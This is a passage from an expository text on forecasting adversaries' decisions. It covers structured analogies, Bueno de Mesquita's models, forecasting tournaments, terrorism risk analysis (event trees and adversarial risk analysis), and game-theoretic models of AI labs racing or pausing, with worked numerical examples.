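Forecasting from experts' memories of similar conflicts costs less than role-playing. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to list past conflicts that resembled the one at hand, rate how similar each was, and say which of the possible decisions its outcome matched. An administrator then derived the forecast from these answers, so that the experts couldn't explain away an inconvenient precedent. Across eight conflicts, these forecasts were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for experts using unaided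 judgement. Experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time, nearly as often as role-players. These experts may also have known more about conflicts of that kind, which could explain some of their accuracy.

This is close to what Kadane and Larkey recommended, since it predicts a rival's choice from how similar people have behaved. It should work less well where there are few precedents. A forecaster can list dozens of nurses' strikes, but would struggle to name two cases in which companies agreed to stop developing their most valuable product.

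### Bueno de Mesquita's bargaining model

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita combines experts' knowledge with game theory. In Cato Unbound's *Fox-Hedging or Knowing* (2011), he says that he asks experts who wants to influence a decision, what outcome each actor now advocates, how much it cares, how flexible it is and how much clout it has. He then uses a computer model to predict what will happen instead of asking the experts, because he thinks knowing the facts about a country gives people no special ability to predict.

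His older model needs only three numbers per actor: its position on a scale, its potential influence, and its salience, or how high a priority the issue is for that actor. Suppose a government is deciding how many months a lab must wait between testing a model and releasing it. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Actor | Position (months) | Influence | Salience | Influence × salience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
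| Ministry | 12 | 50 | 0.4 | 20 |
| Parliamentary committee | 6 | 60 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Industry group | 2 | 40 | 0.9 | 36 |

The model treats the issue as a set of contests between pairs of actors, and each actor asks whether it should challenge each of the others. An actor that cares more is more likely to resist, so the model uses its salience as the probability that it will. As Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, sets it out, the value to A of challenging B is

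S × [P × U(win) + (1 − P) × U(lose)] + (1 − S) × U(win),

where S is B's salience, P is A's chance of winning if B resists, given the support each can expect from others, and U is A's utility.

Suppose the ministry assigns a utility of 1 to winning against the industry group and 0 to losing, and thinks it would win a fight with probability 0.6. If the group would fight with probability 0.9 and otherwise give in, challenging it is worth 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64. If the ministry does nothing, the model assumes that the situation is equally likely to stay the same or change. The ministry values the current situation at 0.4. The model also assumes that an actor that moves without being pushed moves toward the weighted median position, here 6 months, so a change would bring the group closer to the ministry. If the ministry values that change at 0.6, doing nothing is worth 0.5 on average, and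 it should challenge. If its chance of winning a fight were only 0.4, challenging would be worth 0.46, and it should hold back. The model repeats this calculation for every pair of actors, from both sides, and also estimates how each side sees the other's calculation.

The newer model is closer to Harsanyi's games with types. Each actor is unsure whether a rival prefers coercion to compromise, and whether it will fight back or give in when coerced. The actor starts by giving each possibility a probability of 0.5 and updates these probabilities as the rival acts. The actors look only one round ahead, and the game stops when another round is projected to leave them worse off in total.

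### Who checked the 90%

Bueno de Mesquita's models are often credited with 90% accuracy. The figure comes from Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst who evaluated the older model in more than 1,700 cases. In an article carried by the Hoover Institution, Feder says the agency tested the model on scores of issues before the outcomes were known, so the forecasts couldn't have been adjusted to fit the results. But Bueno de Mesquita concedes that most published assessments omit how accuracy was measured.

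Green pointed out that the government analysts who supplied the model's inputs were also right about 90% of the time, which suggests that the model might just be repeating what they already knew. Bueno de Mesquita replied that Green had left out half of Feder's comparison. The model and the analysts both predicted the right direction about 90% of the time, but the model predicted the exact outcome about 60% of the time, twice as often as the analysts. Feder also found that when the two disagreed, the model was right.

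This reply is good if Feder's "bull's-eye" was a clear standard applied equally to the model and the analysts. It also means that the well-known 90% figure doesn't measure what the model adds, because the analysts reached it without the model.

A simpler check is to predict the outcome from the experts' inputs without the game. In the example, the average position, weighted by influence times salience, is (12 × 20 + 6 × 30 + 2 × 36) / 86, or about 5.7 months. Christopher Achen did this for European Union decisions in a comparison of models published in 2006, and the weighted average did as well as or better than any of the more complex models. For those decisions, at least, the useful information was in the experts' account of who wanted what and how much they mattered, and the strategic calculation did not improve the forecasts.

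Bueno de Mesquita answers that the European Union is a hard case for a theory of coercion because its members bargain constantly and trade votes. His newer model beat the alternatives in most tests on the same data. However, the decisions in that data were already on record, and in *Judging Judgment*, Bueno de Mesquita (2010) proposes testing a method on outcomes not known when the prediction was made. He acknowledges that a model by Gerald Schneider and colleagues may do even better.

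Bueno de Mesquita has also forecast events before they happened. In May 2010 he told an investment group that Hosni Mubarak's government in Egypt faced replacement within a year, and Mubarak fell in February 2011. The forecast was impressive, but Bueno de Mesquita warns against judging a method by selected successes. He and his critic Philip Tetlock agree that the proper test is a tournament that compares different methods on the same questions.

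### Forecasting tournaments

In 2010 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, asked for better ways to combine many people's judgements into one forecast. According to Washingtonian's *US Agencies Are Using the Web to Pick Our Brains* (2015), Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and Don Moore won a contract and recruited about 3,000 amateurs for the Good Judgment Project. The amateurs estimated the probability of events such as a leader leaving office by a certain date.

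The project used Brier scores, which measure the squared distance between a probability and what happened. Someone who says 0.7 for an event that occurs is off by 0.3 on "yes" and 0.3 on "no", so the score is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. Lower is better, and always saying 0.5 gives a score of 0.5. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in their 2015 book *Superforecasting* that roughly the top 2% of forecasters in the first year averaged 0.25, while everyone else averaged 0.37. Luck must explain part of that gap, since the project picked these people for their scores, but it can't explain why they kept their lead in later years, when the project grouped them into teams.

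Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that a training lesson of less than an hour improved forecasters' scores by 6 to 11% in each of four years. Participants learned to start from a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in similar cases. For example, if 6 of 20 comparable pay disputes ended in a strike, a forecaster would start at a probability of 0.3 and adjust it in response to news about the current dispute, such as a strike ballot. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues found in 2020 that the most accurate forecasters revised their forecasts often and in small steps.

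Combining forecasts helped more. The project averaged people's probabilities, giving more weight to forecasters with good records, and then moved the average further from 0.5. This last step is reasonable when forecasters know different things. If several people each say 0.7 for separate reasons, someone who knew all the reasons would be more confident than any of them. Squaring the odds, for instance, turns 0.7 into about 0.84. The adjustment makes the group overconfident if they all rely on the same information. In the first two years, the project's combined forecasts beat IARPA's control group by 60% and 78%.

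These results show that directly assessed probabilities can be good, and that people can learn to make them better. They don't show that forecasters should ignore incentives. The same lesson included advice to find out who the powerful actors were and what they wanted, so many of the forecasts presumably included informal reasoning about strategy. The project compared ways of training and combining forecasters, but didn't compare the forecasters with an equilibrium model.

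Language models now forecast such questions too. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from ForecastBench, which scores models only on questions whose answers are not yet known. On a version of the Brier score where lower is better and always answering 0.5 earns 0.25, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. A month later, researchers at the investment firm Bridgewater reported that a system built from language models matched the superforecasters on that benchmark. On a harder set of questions from prediction markets, the system did worse than the market price, but averaging its forecasts with the price did better than the price alone. Both results predate today's much stronger models.

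Many ForecastBench questions are about the future value of an economic series or a count of violent incidents, so a good score isn't direct evidence of skill at predicting a rival's decision. Testing a model on Green's disputes would be more direct, but Green put the descriptions online and published the outcomes, so a model may reproduce the outcomes from its training data.

### If the rules change

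Every score in this section compares a forecast with what happened. A policy analyst needs to know what would happen under a rule that may never be adopted, so there may be no outcome to score.

Tournament organizers can ask conditional questions, such as whether a lab will delay its next model if a regulator fines it. They can score the answer only if the regulator fines the lab, and they never learn what the same lab would have done otherwise. Even accurate answers can mislead people about the effect of a fine. Suppose forecasters correctly give a 0.8 chance of delay with a fine and 0.3 without one. Regulators might mostly fine labs that have just had a serious accident, and those labs would often have delayed anyway. The fine itself could then raise the chance of delay by much less than 0.5.

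Bueno de Mesquita's model at least lets an analyst raise the ministry's influence, run the model again and see how the predicted outcome changes. Bueno de Mesquita calls this political engineering and considers it the ultimate purpose of such models. But the 90% and 60% figures are for forecasts of what did happen. A model with good inputs can get those right and still be wrong about how actors would respond to a change.

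Role-players can act out a new rule as easily as an old one. Green gives an example from 1999, when New Zealand split up its state electricity generator and Contact Energy, a competitor, wanted to know how the new companies would behave. Contact's executives played the rival managers in a series of trading simulations, but the resulting behaviour differed so much from what they expected that they ignored it. Contact had also tried game theory, which a manager there described as "no help at all". The role-play, he said, "had already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost". This is one manager's recollection, and companies whose role-plays were wrong have less reason to report them. A proper test would be to run role-plays before several rule changes, publish the forecasts, and compare their accuracy with that of forecasts by people who had only read the new rules.

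## Security planning against an attacker who adapts

A government uses forecasts of terrorist attacks to decide what to protect, and the terrorists may notice and attack something else. By contrast, a forecast that nurses will strike rarely changes what the nurses do. After September 11, 2001, the US government had to divide a large budget among possible defences, and its advisers disagreed along much the same lines as in 1982. Some asked experts how likely each kind of attack was, while others wanted to work out the attacker's choice from what he wants and knows.

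### Experts' probabilities in an event tree

In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ranked 28 biological agents, including anthrax, by the risk that terrorists would use them to kill people. It used an event tree, a branching diagram in which every branching point is a chance node. Engineers had developed such trees to study nuclear reactor accidents, in which one component fails, then its backup fails, and each failure has a probability.

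The DHS tree had 17 stages, according to *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 2008 review of the assessment. At some stages the attacker made a choice, such as which agent to use or which of eight kinds of target to attack. At others the authorities might catch him or detect the release. The tree represented his choices and these events in the same way, using probabilities supplied by experts.

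A scenario is one path through the tree, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along it. Suppose experts assign a probability of 0.2 to a group planning an attack choosing a certain agent, 0.3 to it then choosing a large building, 0.5 to it escaping arrest, and 0.4 to the release working. The scenario's probability is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.012. If such an attack would kill 5,000 people on average, the scenario adds 60 expected deaths to that agent's total. The largest tree for a single agent had 192,928 scenarios.

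DHS then divided each agent's risk by the total for all 28, so its results gave the agents' relative risk but not the number of deaths to expect. An official could tell from them that one agent was twice as dangerous as another, but not whether a vaccine against either was worth its price.

### The 2008 review

DHS had asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method. The review committee concluded that the probability of an attacker's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It also judged that the assessment contained mathematical errors and that its disease models were too detailed for the available data. The committee advised against using the assessment for any decision until DHS had corrected its faults.

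The committee's main objection was that terrorists adjust their plans to exploit weak defences, while the probabilities in the tree stay fixed at the experts' estimates. Suppose an attacker will use one of two agents. The first would kill 1,000 people on average and the second 600, and experts assign them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Expected deaths are then 880. If a vaccine cuts the first agent's average to 200, the tree's estimate falls to 320. But if the attacker learns about the vaccine and switches to the second agent, expected deaths will be 600.

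The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* offers three alternatives. One is a decision tree drawn from the terrorist's point of view, in which a computer makes each of his choices by selecting the option with the highest expected damage. Another has three steps: the government buys defences, the attacker sees them and picks the most damaging attack, and the government limits the damage with what it has bought. The third is a game-theoretic model. The report also recommends exercises in which people play the terrorists, much like Green's role-plays, but notes that although these reveal weaknesses, they don't show how to divide a budget.

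### What the attacker knows

Brown and Cox (2011), two members of the committee, took the argument further in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. They describe an attacker who learns how the government ranks five possible attacks. He avoids the top two because the government may have prepared for them, avoids the bottom two because they probably won't work, and carries out the one in the middle. Any ranking is therefore wrong as soon as he sees it. A less confident attacker might copy the government's top choice, and then a random ranking would predict his attack as well as an expert one.

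A government can avoid both problems by keeping its ranking secret, but Brown and Cox's main example still applies if it does. An attacker must choose between plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, and plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. If the attacker simply picks the plan more likely to succeed, he picks B. Protecting heavily against B then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, while protecting lightly against both saves 480,000.

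Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. With probability 0.6 he learns that it will, and he attacks with B and succeeds. Otherwise he switches to A, which still has a 30% chance of success. Protecting against B still saves 540,000 lives, but splitting the budget now saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

The defender may not know what the attacker can find out, so the table extends Brown and Cox's numbers to three possibilities. In the last row, the attacker chooses A if both plans would work and gives up if neither would.

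| What the attacker can find out | Chance he tries A | Chance he tries B | Expected deaths, B protected | Expected deaths, budget split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0 | 1 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 0.4 | 0.6 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each will work | 0.3 | 0.42 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox think that a defender can't determine a single correct probability for each attack. They recommend the defence with the fewest expected deaths in its worst row, which here is splitting the budget. But a defender who gives each row a probability of 1/3 also splits the budget, since expected deaths average 194,000 with B protected and 136,000 with the budget split. The first analysis went wrong because it left out what the attacker might learn, which a careful user of subjective probabilities would have included. Brown and Cox themselves say that expert probabilities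 as such are not the problem.

Brown and Cox also suggest that the defender's risk is lowest in the last row, because that is the only row where the attacker sometimes gives up. This seems wrong if risk means expected deaths. Every attack he launches in that row succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack is 0.72, compared with 0.6 when he can't find out anything.

Another of their examples is harder for a defender to deal with. In an invented record of past attacks, 46% of type A attacks succeeded and only 11% of type B, so a defender would strengthen the defences against A. The attackers know, but she doesn't, that well-trained members carried out most of the type A attacks and ordinary members nearly all of the type B ones. Trained members succeeded in 50% of their type A attacks and 10 of their 11 type B attacks, while ordinary members succeeded in 5% and 10%. Type B is therefore easier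 for both groups, and if better defences against A push them towards B, each group will succeed about twice as often. A defender who has never thought of dividing the attackers into two groups can't average over that possibility.

### In defence of the experts

In its reply to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) objected that the probabilities already reflected the attacker's reasoning, even though the tree didn't show it, because the intelligence analysts who supplied them had discussed terrorists' aims and decision-making. DHS also thought the committee's alternatives overestimated terrorists by assuming that an attacker always knows which choices will do the most damage, which even the government's own models couldn't always predict. To predict an attacker's choice, an analyst would need to know how much damage the attacker *expects*, and DHS said that such data did not exist.

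A good objection to assuming the worst is that attackers can misjudge their options. A group that overestimates a poison it can't produce may spend years on it, and a model in which the group knows better will predict a different attack.

DHS (2008) sent with its reply a letter and a technical note by Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who argued that all probabilities, whether about terrorists or reactors, depend on what is known at the time. Experts can assess the probability of an attack given the present defences, then reassess it when the defences change. In the vaccine example, DHS would ask the experts again how likely each agent is now that the vaccine exists.

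That answers the objection that event trees can't represent an attacker who adapts, but it requires experts to estimate many probabilities. A government deciding whether to buy each of ten defensive measures has 1,024 possible combinations, and few people could give sensible and consistent probabilities for all of them.

Ezell and von Winterfeldt had also polled seven risk specialists. Five agreed that event trees are useful for terrorism, and the other two wanted to use other methods as well. The poll shows that the method had respectable supporters, but DHS commissioned the poll, and the specialists didn't necessarily know the 2006 assessment. The committee also had interests. Its chair, Gregory Parnell, had been presenting the terrorist's decision tree at conferences, and Brown had helped develop the three-step model.

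In 2011, Ezell and a colleague wrote that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts can't do this when the terrorists know more than the analysts do. Their answer proves less than they claim, because people use subjective probabilities for things they don't know. A defender who doesn't know whether the attacker has tested plan B can still assign that a probability of 0.5. Her forecast will be less precise than one based on the attacker's test results, but it needn't mislead her.

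Brown and Cox had a better reply to Ezell's claim about a US military system for predicting crises, which aimed to be right 80% of the time. They quoted an evaluation in which a simple model came close to that target by mostly predicting that recent conditions would continue. Such predictions miss the start and end of every conflict, which are the events a government most needs to predict.

### Simulating the attacker's decision

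Adversarial risk analysis keeps the defender's subjective probability but derives it from a model of the attacker. It gives advice to one side only, as Raiffa recommended. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, set it out as a procedure:

1. Write down the attacker's decision as he would see it, with his options and what could follow from each.
2. Put a probability distribution on everything about him that the defender doesn't know, including his utilities and how likely he thinks each attack is to succeed.
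3. Draw one value from each distribution and find the attack with the highest expected utility for an attacker with those values.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The share of draws in which he chooses an attack is the defender's probability for it.
5. Use these probabilities to choose the defence with the highest expected utility for the defender.

If failure is worth nothing to the attacker, the value he places on attack a is

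V(a) = U(a) × Σ π(d) P(a, d),

where U(a) is his utility if the attack succeeds, π(d) is his probability that the defender has chosen defence d, and P(a, d) is the chance he thinks the attack has against that defence. The sum covers all the possible defences. If he can see the defences, only one term remains.

Suppose a group will attack either an airport or a railway station. The defender sets the group's utility for a successful airport attack at 100. For a successful station attack, she assumes it could be anything from 40 to 100, with all values equally likely. She thinks the group estimates its chance of success at the station as 0.5, because anyone can walk in and look around. For the airport, she thinks the group's estimate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.6. The table shows five draws from these ranges.

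| Utility of station attack | Believed chance at airport | Value of airport attack | Value of station attack | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.45 | 45 | 30 | Airport |
| 90 | 0.30 | 30 | 45 | Station |
| 50 | 0.28 | 28 | 25 | Airport |
| 80 | 0.35 | 35 | 40 | Station |
| 70 | 0.55 | 55 | 35 | Airport |

The group chooses the airport in three of these five draws, and over many draws the share settles at 62.5%.

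The defender has enough guards for one site. The guards would halve an attack's chance of success there, and the group would see them. She estimates that without guards, an attack would have a 0.4 chance of succeeding at the airport and 0.5 at the station, and she considers a successful attack equally bad at either site. The third column of the next table keeps the probability of an airport attack at 0.625 whatever she does, as an event tree would if nobody updated it. The fourth column comes from repeating the simulation with the guards in place.

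| Guards | New probability of an airport attack | Chance of a successful attack, old forecast | Chance of a successful attack, new forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.625 | 44% | 44% |
| At the airport | 0.08 | 31% | 47.5% |
| At the station | 0.98 | 34% | 40% |

If the defender relied on the old forecast, she would guard the airport. But visible guards there would send nearly all attacks to the station, which is easier to attack, and she would be worse off than with no guards. Guarding the station is better because it sends the group to the airport, the harder target. The old forecast would be right if the guards wore plain clothes and the group didn't suspect they were there.

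Experts could reach the same decision by reassessing the attack probabilities for each placement of the guards, as Ezell and von Winterfeldt recommend. They would have to work out for themselves that the probability of an airport attack drops from 0.625 to about 0.08, which the simulation calculates.

The simulation can also repeat the mistake that Brown and Cox warned about. If the group has secretly tested the airport's security, it will mostly attack the airport when its chances there are good. If its estimates are accurate, its chance of success averages 0.46 in the draws where it chooses the unguarded airport, so the defender should use 0.46 instead of 0.4.

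An earlier method by Paté-Cornell and Guikema, which Rios and Rios Insua discuss, turns guesses about an attacker into a forecast more directly. It uses a single best estimate for each unknown and makes each attack's probability proportional to its value to the attacker. In the example, with average values and no guards, the airport is worth 40 to the group and the station 35, so the airport's probability would be 40/75, or 0.53. Rios and Rios Insua object that an attacker who maximizes expected utility would always choose the better option. The objection holds for an ideal attacker, but a forecaster could allow for a real attacker's mistakes by using quantal response in the simulation.

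### When the attacker thinks about the defender

Suppose the guards wear plain clothes, but the group knows that they are at one site or the other. The group has to estimate the probability that they are at the airport, and the defender has to guess that estimate. The estimate depends on what the group thinks the defender expects, which is the same regress that the two labs faced in the pause game.

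The defender should put the guards at the airport if she thinks an attack there is more than 5/9 likely. She might assume that the group does not know what she expects and treats every value of her probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The group then thinks there is a 4/9 chance that the guards are at the airport. In the simulation, a group with that belief attacks the airport in 69% of draws. She should therefore guard the airport, and an attack will succeed 29% of the time.

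If the group follows this reasoning, it will be sure that the guards are at the airport and will attack the station in 92% of draws. A defender who foresees this should guard the station. But if the group foresees her move, it will attack the airport 98% of the time, so she should guard the airport. Each further step of reasoning reverses the advice, so adding steps never settles which site to guard.

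Analysts stop the regress when they judge that they know too little to continue. Rios and Rios Insua add levels as long as the defender has some information about them, and finish with a distribution that represents ignorance, like the one from 0 to 1 above. They then check whether a different final distribution would change the advice. If it would, the defender needs more intelligence about the attacker before she relies on the result.

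Another reason to stop early is that people in experiments rarely reason beyond the second level of level-k, except in highly structured games such as chess, according to *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020). Each extra level also requires the defender to guess another set of utilities, the chances of success and a forecast of the other side's choice.

Rios and Rios Insua give the example of a defender deciding whether to put undercover marshals on aircraft. She thinks there is a 0.8 chance that she faces terrorists who analyse her decision, and a 0.2 chance that she faces a group she knows less about. For the first group, a computer repeatedly draws preferences and beliefs they might attribute to her, and calculates whether she would use marshals in each case. The results give the terrorists' forecast of her choice. A second round of draws then predicts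 what the terrorists will do, and they attempt a hijacking 84% of the time. For the other group, she skips the simulation of her own decision and guesses that they think marshals are about 75% likely. They attempt a hijacking 39% of the time. The overall probability of an attempted hijacking is 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.39, or 0.75.

With this forecast, the defender's expected utility is 74 if she uses marshals and 46 if she doesn't. But her utilities imply that marshals are better whenever a hijacking attempt is more than about 31% likely. She would use them even if she were certain to face the second group. She only needs to know whether the probability is above or below 31%, and she might have been able to guess that directly.

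### Forecasting the attacker or preparing for the worst

Banks and colleagues complain that game-theoretic advice tends to be pessimistic and expensive because it assumes that the opponent will do the most damaging thing possible. They consider none of their objections to game theory decisive, however. Assuming the worst would have worked well for the airport and the station. If visible guards are at the station, the most damaging attack is on the airport and succeeds 40% of the time. If they are at the airport or not deployed, an attack on the station succeeds 50% of the time. A defender who prepares for the worst therefore guards the station, as the simulation recommended, without knowing what the group wants.

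If the guards wear plain clothes, the defender can do better by choosing their location at random. If she puts them at the airport on one day in three and at the station on the others, an attack on the airport succeeds with probability 1/3 × 0.2 + 2/3 × 0.4, and one on the station with probability 1/3 × 0.5 + 2/3 × 0.25. Both equal 1/3, so the group gains nothing from knowing her rule as long as it can't see where the guards are that day. The defender who relied on the simulation expected 29% of attacks to succeed, but 47.5% succeed if the group is one step ahead of her. The US Coast Guard has tried a similar approach. *How to Quantify Deterrence and Reduce Critical Infrastructure Risk* describes its work with the University of Southern California on PROTECT, a model for randomizing patrols.

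A forecast can help more when the defender knows something that the equilibrium leaves out. In another of Rios and Rios Insua's examples, a defender has secretly divided her resources equally between two sites. She can move some of them while the attacker watches, and an attack is less likely to succeed where she has more. If the attacker knew the original division, she should leave the sites equal, and an attack would succeed half the time. But she believes that he overestimates what she has at the first site. In the simulation, her best choice is to move 15% of her resources from the first site to the second, leaving 35% and 65%. This encourages his mistake, and she predicts a 0.94 probability that he will attack the second site.

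If she is right about him, an attack will succeed about 37% of the time, but if he knows the original division, he will attack the first site and succeed 65% of the time. So her intelligence about the attacker is valuable, but acting on it carries a risk that equal protection avoids.

### Moving the guesswork

Adversarial risk analysis replaces the defender's guess about the probability of an airport attack with guesses about the group's utilities and beliefs, which she can't observe either. Rios and Rios Insua defend this by saying that separate questions let her use different experts. An engineer may know how hard the airport looks to attack, and someone who has studied the group's statements may know how much it wants to attack. With the event tree, one person had to combine these judgments in their head.

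In *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, Merrick and Parnell (2011) compared event trees, decision trees, game theory and several combined methods on one illustrative problem, screening shipping containers for radioactive material. They found that predicting an attacker's choices directly requires a complex judgement, especially when the attacker adapts to the defences. Adversarial risk analysis helped to break this judgement into parts and showed how the risk changed with the defences. This is evidence that the method makes an expert's reasoning easier to inspect. Whether the resulting probabilities are more accurate remains untested, because Merrick and Parnell compared the methods' assumptions and results without checking forecasts against real attacks.

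Green and Armstrong's poor results with role thinking give some reason to doubt adversarial risk analysis, which also asks people to imagine the other side's position. This method is much more systematic than role thinking, and it carries people's uncertainty through to the forecast, but it can't correct a mistaken idea of what the other side wants.

Recalculating with different estimates can show whether a mistake matters. Suppose the defender has underestimated how much the group wants to hit the station, and the utility should range from 70 to 130. The probability of an attack on the unguarded airport falls from 0.625 to 0.26, so her forecast was badly wrong. But visible guards at the station are still the best choice, with attacks succeeding 38% of the time, compared with 50% if she guards the airport. Suppose instead that the group cares mainly about the airport, and the utility of hitting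 the station is between 0 and 40. Visible guards at the airport then cut the chance of a successful attack to 24%, while guards at the station leave it at 40%. So the defender should ask her intelligence agencies whether the group would accept the station as a substitute for the airport. If they are confident that it would, a more exact estimate of how much it wants to attack the station would add little.

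## What equilibrium models of the AI race predict

Economists and philosophers have built formal models in which AI labs or states choose how fast to develop a dangerous technology, and have solved them for equilibria. None of the models below has a record of scored forecasts, so for now a forecaster has to judge them by their assumptions, what those assumptions imply, and whether any behavior by the labs could prove them wrong.

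Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In that model, each team decides once how much safety to give up for speed and can't watch the others and react. Competition pushes the teams to give up more safety.

### Firms that stop for good

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance their technology at the same fixed speed until each decides to stop. A firm that stops can never restart. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The danger comes only from reaching new capabilities, so once both firms have stopped, they can safely keep earning from the technology they have.

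Fudenberg and Koh begin with a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, he answered "I think so". His answer didn't commit him to anything, but it fits a model in which each firm wants to stop only if the other does.

A firm deciding whether to carry on compares how fast further progress would raise its profits with the hazard (the rate at which disaster arrives). If another month of progress would permanently raise its profits by 4%, the firm should carry on with a 3% risk of disaster that month, but stop if the risk is 5%.

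Suppose each firm sees at once when the other stops, and it is common knowledge that both are rational. In every equilibrium, the more advanced firm stops between two dates. The earliest is when a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. The latest is when a firm level with its rival would stop if it believed the rival was about to stop too. A firm that stops on the latest date knows that its rival will see this, reason the same way and stop as well, so neither has a reason to continue. In one example, where the firms compete for market share, the two dates are about 1.9 and 3.5 in the model's units of time.

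If two labs could see each other and still raced past the latest date, that would refute this prediction. But calculating the date requires knowing the hazard at each level of technology, which nobody has measured, so a defender of the model could always reply that the hazard was lower than assumed.

The prediction also depends on where the danger comes from. Fudenberg and Koh sketch a variant in which existing systems stay dangerous after everyone stops developing. A firm then stops when the growth in its profits falls below λ′/(r + λ), where λ is the hazard, λ′ is how fast the hazard rises with further development, and r is the rate at which the firm discounts future profits. Because stopping doesn't remove the existing danger, a hazard that is severe but doesn't rise with development never stops the race. Adding the same amount of hazard at every level of technology even makes the race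 longer, because firms have less expected future profit to lose, whereas in the original model more hazard always makes it shorter.

### When news of a stop arrives late

In practice, a lab may not learn for some time that a rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh add a random delay before a firm finds out. In their example, if the unit of time is a year, a firm's own progress raises its profits by about 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers them by about 25%, and the firm discounts future profits at 10%. The hazard rate is 1 a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster in a year of racing.

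Counted in years of current profit, stopping together at once is worth 10 to each firm. Racing until disaster is worth 1.18, and stopping while the rival never stops is worth 0.74. (The general results assume a discount rate above 25% for these growth rates. The example breaks that condition, but all its values are finite.)

If the firms are certain of each other's rationality, racing until disaster is an equilibrium only when a firm takes more than 15 years on average to learn that its rival has stopped. If firms learn this sooner, a firm whose rival is racing does better by stopping first. Stopping together is so much better for the firms than racing that even a small chance of the rival noticing before a disaster makes stopping first worthwhile.

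### A probability inside the equilibrium

Each firm may also be unsure whether the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh model this uncertainty with types, as Harsanyi did. A firm is either rational, with the payoffs above, or a type that never stops. Each firm initially assigns the same probability p to the other being rational.

Two rational firms can now stop in two ways. They can both stop on a date that each expects the other to choose, or one can stop first and hope the other notices and follows. The table gives the average value of each option to a rational firm when p is 8.3%. Racing until disaster is still worth 1.18.

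| Average delay before a firm notices a stop | Both stop on the expected date | Keep racing until the other's stop is confirmed | Stop first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 |
| 2 years | 1.51 | 1.53 | 0.95 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 |

If a firm needs four years to detect that its rival has stopped, and it expects a rational rival to stop today, it does best to stop today too. It could keep racing until it has proof that the rival stopped, but a disaster would probably happen first. If detection takes two years, the proof arrives soon enough that waiting is better. The rival reasons the same way, so neither stops. Stopping first is still worth less than racing, so faster detection removes the only way they had of stopping, which was for both to stop at the same time.

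With a six-month delay, stopping first becomes better than racing, since a rational rival will notice quickly and follow. So when p is 8.3%, every equilibrium is a race to disaster if the average delay is between about 7 months and 2.3 years, but not if it is somewhat shorter or longer. Even at six months, the theorem only guarantees that the chance of two rational firms racing forever is at most 90%.

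For any given delay, levels of trust fall into three ranges. With a two-year delay, every equilibrium is a race to disaster if p is below 8.7%. Between 8.7% and 17.4%, there is one equilibrium in which rational firms stop immediately and another in which nobody ever stops. Above 17.4%, a firm does better by stopping first if its rival is likely enough to keep racing, which limits the chance that two rational firms both race forever. That chance is at most 71% when p is 20% and at most about 4% when p is 50%.

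A forecaster who knew everything else about this race would still have to estimate p. Depending on its value, the same model predicts certain disaster, leaves open whether the firms stop or race, or predicts that two rational firms will almost certainly stop. Kadane and Larkey wanted players to assess probabilities like this from evidence about their rivals, and the equilibrium analysis doesn't replace that assessment. It does show why a forecaster needs the probability and which values would change the forecast. It also shows, surprisingly, that better monitoring can make two distrustful labs less likely to stop.

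The boundaries also depend on the other numbers. If the hazard is 0.6 a year instead of 1, the middle zone disappears, and every equilibrium is a race to disaster unless p is above 38%. Firms lose less by racing when the technology is less dangerous, so stopping takes more trust.

If p is 12%, the common prior also means that the choice of equilibrium barely affects the outcome. When the firms' beliefs are accurate, both firms are rational only 1.4% of the time. Otherwise at least one of them never stops, so the race nearly always ends in disaster. The choice of equilibrium would have a large effect only if the firms underestimated each other, which the common prior rules out on average. An outside forecaster who drops the common prior needs to estimate both how likely each lab is to be willing to stop and how likely its rival thinks that is. If each lab is 90% likely to be willing but gives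 the other only a 5% chance, both will race, even though both would have been willing to stop 81% of the time.

### Firms that can slow down and speed up again

Real pauses are usually temporary. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for this by letting each of two firms choose any speed from zero to a maximum of 1 and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is below 1. A catastrophe is possible only while the more advanced firm is above the level that safety research has reached, and the hazard can grow as the gap widens.

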